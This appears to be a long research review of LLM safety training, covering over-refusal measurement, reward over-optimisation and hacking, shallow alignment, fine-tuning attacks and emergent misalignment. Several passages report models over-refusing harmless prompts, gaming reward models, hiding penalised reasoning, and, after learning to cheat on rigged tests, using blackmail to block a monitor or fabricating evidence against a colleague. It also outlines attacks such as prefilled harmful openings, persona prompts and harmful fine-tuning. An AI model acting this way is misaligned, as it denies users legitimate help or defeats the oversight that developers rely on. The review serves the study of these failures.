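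Models may refuse harmless requests for more complicated reasons than wording shared with harmful ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026) divides existing remedies into those that sharpen the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts during training and those that adjust the network's internal activity while it runs. According to the paper, neither kind explains well why a model trained on correct labels still refuses harmless requests.

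### Measuring over-refusal

A single refusal rate mixes justified refusals with unjustified ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore measure two rates:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(harmful reply | toxic prompt)

Researchers tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on four benchmarks and collected over 7 million replies. A model judge sorted each reply into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and a smaller set of toxic prompts.

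| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.032, but this near-zero result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the rates Al Hasan and Biswas list for OR-Bench have a correlation of about −0.4, meaning that models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give somewhat fewer harmful replies. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore go too far in concluding that a model's refusal rate is essentially unrelated to how it handles harmful prompts. Still, the Qwen model did well on both measures, so a low rate of harmful replies doesn't require a high rate of over-refusal.

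Measured over-refusal rates depend heavily on the benchmark. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.56% of those in XSTest, which pairs safe questions with similar unsafe ones. The choice of judge affects measured refusals less than measured harm. Scores from two model judges from different families had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. The judges disagreed mostly about replies that gave partial help or added a disclaimer.

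One researcher checked 50 XSTest cases described as disagreements between the judges, and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. Those numbers add up to 88, but they could add up to at most 50 if the judges had given different labels in every case, so the check doesn't settle which judge is more reliable.

Models also refuse harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. On a benchmark about hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. When a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Penalty models make a similar error when they rate text as abusive because it mentions a minority. Meanwhile, prompts about mental disability drew the highest rate of harmful replies for any group, 8.99% from Airavata.

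The audit can't isolate the effect of a penalty, because the developers trained these models in many different ways. It also leaves out the leading commercial models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that two of its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, very rarely refused harmless prompts related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing or bias. That month, it also reported that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, refused malicious requests in Anthropic's cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones.

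### Competing rewards for reasoning and reply

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final reply, which should help them tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning often only confirms a decision the model would have made anyway. They gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely explored a harmful reading of the prompt in their reasoning, and when they did, their final replies also tended to be more harmful.

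Their remedy rewards the two parts for opposite things. On harmful prompts, a moderation service gives the reasoning z and the final reply y each a harm score between 0 and 1, and the rewards are

reward for the reasoning = min(harm(z), 0.3)

reward for the final reply = 1 − harm(y)

The first reward, capped at 0.3, is for thinking through what a harmful answer would involve, and the second is for giving a safe reply anyway. On harmless prompts, the model is rewarded only for helpfulness. Kim and Kumar expect a model that has considered both readings of an ambiguous request to be better at recognising the innocent one.

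Two simpler versions failed. The first added the reward for the reasoning to the reward for the reply and applied the total to every token. If the reasoning scored 0.3 and the reply 0.98, every token received 1.28. The model learned to write safe replies easily, so the reply reward soon stopped improving, while the reasoning became more and more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the replies to them less helpful.

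In the second version, the researchers skipped samples whose final reply was already as safe as possible. The reasoning then became less harmful, contrary to the aim, because safe reasoning and safe replies tended to occur together in the starting model. Training became stable only when the reasoning and the reply each received a separate reward and a separate advantage, calculated by comparing each part with the same part of other samples.

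Kim and Kumar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They measured safety as the share of attacks it resisted, and compliance as the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts it answered. The combined score is the quadratic mean of the two:

score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

The new model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained with a reward for only the final reply and 0.910 for one trained with the summed reward applied to every token. A 7-billion-parameter model from earlier work scored 0.909.

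The quadratic mean is an odd choice for measuring balance, because it slightly favours models with unequal rates. A model with rates of 1.0 and 0.8 scores 0.906, while one with 0.9 on both scores 0.900, and a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. We therefore can't tell from the 0.038 advantage alone how much over-refusal fell. The researchers made each of the three main versions by averaging the weights from four training runs, because results varied between runs.

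The method also moves some harmful text from the reply into the reasoning, so a developer who shows users the reasoning would have to hide or rewrite it. The method is therefore better suited to penalizing what users see than to penalizing everything the model writes.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores, as OpenAI does, also discourages bare refusals. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the question about igniting a firework compound, which o3 had answered in full. GPT-5 declined to give technical figures, but it named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for choosing a supplier.

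### When the score improves and the replies get worse

A policy that still answers every question can also avoid the penalty by exploiting the penalty model's mistakes. Suppose the penalty model reliably detects insults but misses contempt in polite language. At first, training removes insults, and both the penalty score and people's opinion of the replies improve. Once few insults remain, the policy can lower its penalty further only by exploiting subtler errors, for example by expressing the same contempt more politely. The score then keeps improving while people see no benefit or find the replies worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The gap between the classifier's counts and those made by people in Peng and colleagues' science-fiction test may be a mild case.

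Over-optimisation is hard to study with human judges because they would have to rate replies throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies to maximise the smaller models' scores. They could then compare the score a policy was maximising with the gold score at every stage.

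The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller scorer's rating kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

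With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, then falls back to zero, the starting policy's average, when d reaches 7.4. A developer who watched only the smaller scorer would see its score rise steadily, although the final replies would be no better than the original ones.

Random error explains part of the gap. If the scorer's rating is the true quality plus independent noise, some of the highest-rated replies were simply lucky. The share of the rating gain that is real is then

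Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a third of the variance of true quality, three-quarters of the apparent gain is real. Normally distributed or suitably bounded noise would slow the improvement but never reverse it, so the fall in quality must have another cause. The likely cause is that the policy eventually produces replies unlike any the scorer was trained on.

With better scorers, the gold score began to fall later. Larger scorers and those trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy as a smaller policy's did.

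### What delays the fall

The simplest safeguard is to stop training near the point where reply quality peaks. To find that point, the developer needs an independent measure, such as regular human ratings of a sample of new replies. If those ratings fall while the penalty score keeps improving, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model.

A KL penalty has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that it made the gold score level off sooner, but that once the policy had moved a given distance, the score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the settings they used. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a KL penalty limits how much damage a faulty scorer can do, but the policy still maximises the same faulty score within a smaller range.

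More annotations allow the policy to move further safely, but each addition helps less than the one before. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the average true gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in true quality between replies, and p the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and M is 10,000, the logarithm is 5.3, so raising K above 5.3 cannot increase the highest possible gain. With ten times as many comparisons, the useful limit on K rises to 7.6, but the highest possible gain rises by only 20%.

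Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people, and trained smaller scorers on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted. They selected or reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written, so the formula still needs testing on models that change during training.

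Several scorers can also help, because a reply that exploits one scorer's error may not fool the others. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious way to combine uncertain rewards. Rewritten for penalties, with a penalty weight of 1, it is

combined penalty = β · log(average of exp(c/β))

where c is each scorer's penalty and β is the KL coefficient. Suppose three scorers give a reply penalties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.37. With β = 0.2, the formula gives 0.69, closer to the highest of the three. As β grows, the result approaches the average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the highest penalty.

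But this caution means that an innocent reply gets nearly twice the average penalty if the third scorer is wrong, which makes refusing more attractive. Using several scorers also doesn't correct mistakes they all make, and scorers trained on the same annotations will probably share many.

### Moral style without moral judgment

A policy can also learn to sound morally serious without judging any better. This happened when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a self-judging version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters. They rewarded good arguments instead of penalising bad replies, but a penalty for poor moral reasoning could have the same effect.

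The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A logic program confirmed that, as they had encoded each dilemma, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, which ruled out easy compromises. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, writing eight replies each time. It then compared every pair of replies twice, once in each order. If it chose a different reply when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. A length penalty kept replies from winning just because they were longer.

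On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, the judge gave the same verdict whichever argument came first about two-thirds of the time. Those consistent verdicts matched people's preferences in 78.5% of cases overall, and in 93.3% where the preference was strongest. However, the researchers had no human ratings of the trained model's own arguments.

Training made the model use "must" and "should" more often, by about one standard deviation between the first and second passes through the dilemmas. Much of the increase came with longer replies, but about a quarter remained after the researchers allowed for length. The model also gave fewer reasons and concessions, using "because", "though" and "even if" less often. These changes matched what the reward favoured, which was "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers measured.

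The model adopted a new style but didn't use any ethical theory more deeply. When it argued as a follower of Kant, for example, its use of Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand.

The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on. They checked whether its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changed when they swapped the order of the options. Using 1,391 posts from people asking for advice, they measured how often the model sided with the poster and how often it accepted the poster's framing, meaning the assumptions built into the question. For example, if someone asks how to punish a partner for talking to an ex, a reply that discusses suitable punishments accepts the assumption that the partner deserves one. Finally, they asked the model to choose the moral of a fable from five options.

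| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained model with four chosen examples in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the trained model accepted users' framing more often because a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs something to base them on, and the user's premise is the easiest one to use. The last column fits this explanation. With four well-chosen examples, the untrained model was even more consistent and sided with the narrator less often, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

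The consistency was also limited to the task the model was trained on. When the trained model compared pairs of human arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training. A developer who tested only whether the model's own verdicts stayed the same would have missed both this and its greater acceptance of users' assumptions.

Two variations did not solve the problem. The first trained a model on invented dilemmas instead of ones from novels. Its style was much the same, so the style came from the reward rather than from old books. This model sided with the narrator 4.6 percentage points more often than the main model did. The second variation let the reward also shape the model's written reasoning. The resulting model recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on fables, but it accepted users' framing 5.8 points more often than the main model did.

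The evidence comes from one small model, with one training run per version. The drop on fables is modest, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points. Nobody tried a separate, fixed judge, so part of the effect may come from the model judging itself. But a better judge of arguments might not be enough, since someone can argue skilfully from a false premise. A reward for moral judgment would also have to depend on whether the reply should have accepted the premise.

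### Adding penalties as new exploits appear

Fixing one known exploit often leaves the policy with others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate scorer, and found the same rise and fall in quality. Models were known to make replies look better by lengthening them, but correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

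Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore add penalties during training, as new exploits appear. Every five training steps, a large language model examines 32 recent replies with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one new penalty to the list. A smaller model judge then checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

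R(x, y) = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply to the reply)

The algorithm removes a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it. All of this runs alongside training, which doesn't have to pause for new penalties.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. They measured quality with two outside benchmarks, which use different scales and were not used in the reward.

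| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy trained on the reward model alone got a higher reward score than the policy trained with penalties, but wrote worse replies. About 60% of its counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The language model found 20 such patterns in the counselling run. At the end of training, the average reply contained more than four of them without penalties and fewer than two with penalties.

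The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so its preferences may have influenced both the training and the scores. A second judge, Kimi-K3, also gave a higher score to the policy trained with penalties, 4.06 compared with 3.54 at step 200. About half of the gain near the end of training came from natural communication, one of the benchmark's five parts, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases. The gain was 1.14 on that part and 0.19 on clinical accuracy.

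Some habits also appeared in the written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. For example, without penalties, the share of reasoning that mentioned the story prompts' source, an online forum, grew from 1% to 59%. Penalising written reasoning can train a model to hide that reasoning.

The results don't show that the process converges. A few habits disappeared within several steps of being penalized, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, and the list of habits tended to grow. Both benchmark scores still fell after their peaks, but over 200 steps the penalties delayed the decline and made it much smaller. It is unknown whether new exploits would eventually run out or whether the penalties would only postpone the decline in a longer run.

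Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the discovered habits, adding about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000. Each new comparison paired a highly rated reply that triggered no penalties with one that triggered some. The new reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy with it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy developed mostly different habits. Adding penalties during this training again gave better results than using the new reward model alone.

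Training on whole conversations did not prevent exploits either. Although the reward model could then detect repetition across replies, many of the same exploits returned, such as asking several questions at once.

The experiments dealt with tiresome habits, but a moral penalty may have to address much rarer faults. The method accepts a new penalty only if the language model finds the habit in replies to at least two of the 16 prompts it samples. If one reply in 1,000 made light of a user's grief, and such replies occurred independently, the chance of finding two in the same sample at any point in a 200-step run would be about 2%. Finding rare faults would require much larger samples or a deliberate search for bad replies, as in RePULSe.

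## Whether the change holds outside the training prompts

A penalty acts only on the replies that the policy samples during training. Its other possible replies change indirectly, because the same weights produce all of them. Suppose training makes cruel replies rare when users ask about family quarrels. The policy may have become less cruel in general, or it may only have learned to begin gently when a question mentions a sister, and it would earn the same reward either way.

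Researchers can test whether the change holds outside the training prompts in three ways. They can ask the model about topics that the training left out, add instructions that push it towards immoral replies, or train it on something else and then measure it again. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### New topics

An and Du, and Tennant and colleagues, found gains on unseen dilemmas and renamed games, but these tests closely resembled the training material. *HarmBench*, a collection of harmful prompts written to defeat a model's defences, is a harder test. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) used it to evaluate policies trained with a reward model and a cost model, neither of which had been trained on HarmBench prompts. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o-mini rated these policies' replies as substantially less harmful than the starting model's.

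The gain seems smaller when the task changes as well as the topic. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to spot malicious intent and leave out harmful details. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored only modestly higher than the methods it was compared with on MoReBench, which tests reasoning about moral choices. Refusing to help a burglar may draw on different skills from weighing a promise against a friend's welfare.

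### Moral training under pressure from the prompt

Singh tested whether training a model with moral rewards in a game protects it when it is told to play an immoral persona. Singh trained three models: Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copied the model's last move. One version of each model learned from the game's payoff alone, one was also rewarded for moral moves, and one was rewarded for moral reasoning instead.

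The test consisted of 30 short stories about topics such as corruption, loyalty and whistleblowing, each with four possible actions. Every action had a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), based on five ratings, including harm and deception. The models chose actions without a persona and then under each of five personas. The table shows how much the average score worsened under the personas.

| Model | No extra training | Game payoff only | Reward for moral moves | Reward for moral reasoning |
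|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 27 billion | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.027 |

For the largest model, the drop from 0.162 to 0.031 is too large to attribute to chance. The 9-billion-parameter model improved too, but less reliably. The Llama results are mostly inconclusive, because the personas barely affected the original model and all the confidence intervals overlap.

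Asking trained models to role-play as a named fictional character could still make them choose immoral actions. In one story, a poor family needs medicine for a sick child while a wealthy customer waits. A morally trained 27-billion-parameter model sold the medicine to the family, but served the wealthy customer when playing a ruthless character. Across the 30 stories, this persona raised the score of the model trained on moral reasoning from 0.032 to 0.125, where higher is worse. The 9-billion-parameter version reached 0.288, slightly worse than the original model's 0.246. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt reduced the effect by only 1% to 14% in the largest model, and made the smaller models worse in most conditions.

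Singh then ran a larger experiment on the 27-billion-parameter model, with 205 stories, five training runs per version and personas in a quarter of the training games. Scores worsened by 0.175 for the original model and by 0.030 for the one rewarded for moral reasoning. A model that saw the same personas but received random rewards over the same range worsened by 0.168, so neither practice with personas nor PPO updates themselves explain why the model rewarded for moral reasoning worsened less.

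That control doesn't prove the moral content of the reward mattered. Random rewards don't push the weights in any consistent direction, and a judge that rewarded some other quality, such as clear reasoning, might also have made the model harder to sway. Singh acknowledges that this comparison is missing. The reward for moral moves is even harder to interpret. The model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds, so just 10 of 3,040 sampled games earned that reward, yet the scores worsened by only 0.045.

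In the first experiment, moral training also lowered the largest model's accuracy on 200 ETHICS questions from 78.0% to 66.5%. The model still answered in the right format but changed its verdicts. With so few questions, the true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 20 points. The smaller models showed no drop, and the 9-billion-parameter one gained slightly. Resisting a bad influence and judging everyday cases correctly are evidently separate abilities, so a developer who tested only resistance would have missed the largest model's loss of accuracy.

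The story test at least doesn't depend on the Claude model that scored the moral reasoning, whose scores nobody checked against people's judgments. But the story ratings come from a single research group, which didn't measure how much its annotators agreed with each other.

### A change in the first few words

Much of the change from safety training may be in how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base versions, without safety training, by measuring the next-token probabilities at each position in the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

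Starting a reply with a refusal made even a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave harmful replies to 68.6% of a set of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". When a reply began with part of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went from almost never producing harmful content to producing it more than half the time.

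Reinforcement learning can produce this pattern because it scores the policy's own replies. Once a policy almost always refuses a harmful request, it rarely samples a reply that starts to comply, so the penalty has few chances to change how such a reply would continue. If the reply is made to start with a different word, the harmful continuation may be as likely as it was before training.

The size of the updates adds to the effect. A policy-gradient update changes the score of a sampled token in proportion to

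advantage × (1 − p)

where p is the token's current probability. An opening word with a probability of 0.05 gets a factor of 0.95, while a later word with a probability of 0.95 gets only 0.05. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove a similar result for two other training methods. After the first few words, they argue, the base model can already continue a refusal by itself, so the later words teach it little. Their proof assumes that the later words are almost certain. In their measurements the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, so the real effect is probably weaker than in the proof.

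This shortcut suits requests that a model can simply refuse. But during training the model also makes contemptuous remarks in the middle of otherwise helpful replies, and the penalty can act on them there. The evidence on shallow training comes mostly from dangerous requests, so it may not apply equally to a penalty for everyday immorality.

Training can also affect later parts of the reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made it more robust to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate scoring model, and divided the training into stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as ordinary DPO overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100.

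In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model learns to assess a request before committing to an answer. The change spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades in the reply. The first words matter less in this design because the model doesn't make its decision there.

### What remains inside the model

A model that stops producing toxic text may still contain the components that produced it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2, which predates the current generation of models, and identified vectors in the network that make toxic words more likely when active. They then trained the model with DPO rather than a policy gradient method. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

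The toxic vectors hardly changed. Small adjustments throughout the network shifted its internal activity so that the vectors were active less often. When the researchers made just seven of them easier to activate, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, accept that DPO barely changes the weights but dispute that reduced activity in toxic neurons explains the drop in toxicity. In GPT-2 and three larger models, they copied the activity of the toxic neurons from the trained version into the untrained one, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop. The rest came from tiny shifts in neurons across the network. After training, roughly half of the neurons pushed towards less toxic text and the other half towards more, but the net effect was less toxicity.

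On either account, training changes the model's behavior without erasing what it learned from toxic text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method intended to remove the toxic representations, but the experiments used only GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

In Singh's policy-gradient experiment, moral rewards changed the 27-billion-parameter model's internal activity far more than random rewards did. Yet one direction in the trained model's activity accounted for much of the benefit. When Singh added this direction to the original model at a single layer, without any training, the model gained 83% of the average resistance to personas that PPO had produced, but only 29% of the resistance to the named character. A single direction may not have been enough against that character because some parts of the trained network helped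 the model resist it while others helped the model play along.

Models can also show internal signs that a reply is harmful and still produce it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that these signs become clearer the further a model gets into a harmful reply, and that they are easiest to read at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. A developer could therefore check for them partway through a reply instead of relying on the model to refuse at the start.

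### Later training that undoes the change

Companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, which can unintentionally weaken its safety training. Weakening it deliberately takes very little effort. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The updates mostly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of its replies.

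Harmless examples can have almost the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, until neither model complied with any harmful test request. They then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions. Some runs updated all the weights and others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

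| Model and update | Harmful compliance after 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama, LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen, all weights | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 2.5% | 16.7% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, but that does not fit the Llama results well. After 5,000 examples, that model scored close to chance, so the fine-tuning had damaged far more than its refusals. The Qwen results fit their description better. Qwen lost only five points on MMLU after 100 examples but complied with two-thirds of the harmful requests. The LoRA runs also show that safety can decline slowly while general knowledge stays nearly intact.

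Fine-tuning suppressed the model's refusals rather than erasing them. Copying the final layer's activity from the original Llama model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. A developer can therefore repair this kind of damage with a few safety examples, but has to test for it first.

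One explanation for the damage is that training can start out in a direction that doesn't affect safety and still bend towards weights that do. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives conditions under which the resulting loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. A change of direction during training would explain why methods that only keep the first updates away from safety-related weights can fail.

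The kind of later training matters too. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on example answers with models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The fine-tuned models became substantially more harmful. The models trained by reinforcement learning showed no significant change, though this doesn't rule out a small loss of safety. Reinforcement learning probably changes a model's other behavior less because it works with text the model already tends to write, instead of training it to imitate someone else's answers.

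None of these experiments fine-tuned a model whose safety came from PPO with a moral penalty, and Guo and colleagues list models trained with PPO among the cases they didn't test. The fine-tuning results are a reason to repeat moral tests after every later round of training, but they don't measure how quickly a penalty's effect would disappear.

### When exploiting the reward spreads to other misbehaviour

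Reinforcement learning can also make a model behave worse in situations that the training didn't cover. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems, gave it hints about how to cheat, and made the tests deliberately wrong so that an honest solution would fail.

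By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. They also behaved worse in tests unrelated to programming. In one test, a model could use blackmail to block a new system that would monitor it. In another, it could invent evidence against a colleague to gain more influence. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such change.

The best-known countermeasure is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but in Jose and Stastny's tests it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never cheated, probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach the model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Golechha and colleagues, in another replication from 2026, found no measurable benefit, so whether the method works may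 depend on the model or the set-up.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described cheating favourably and defended this view when challenged, but its stated views poorly predicted how later training would change it. After it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

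Countermeasures can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful replies. The model gave almost no malicious answers in standard tests, but when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, 22.3% were malicious, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming. Further training on up to 10,000 good replies didn't reliably remove the effect. In models trained with inoculation prompting, innocent prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even when they had the opposite meaning.

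These models learned from examples. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, as they would in reinforcement learning.

A policy that learns to fool a penalty model is also exploiting its reward, but it is uncertain whether this would spread in the same way. The programming cheats were blatant, and the prompts pointed them out. A policy that drifts from open insults to polite contempt may never represent this as cheating, and results from inoculation prompting suggest that the spread depends partly on how the model interprets its behaviour. A developer could test the trained policy on unrelated tasks, using both ordinary prompts and prompts that imitate the wording and format of the moral training data.
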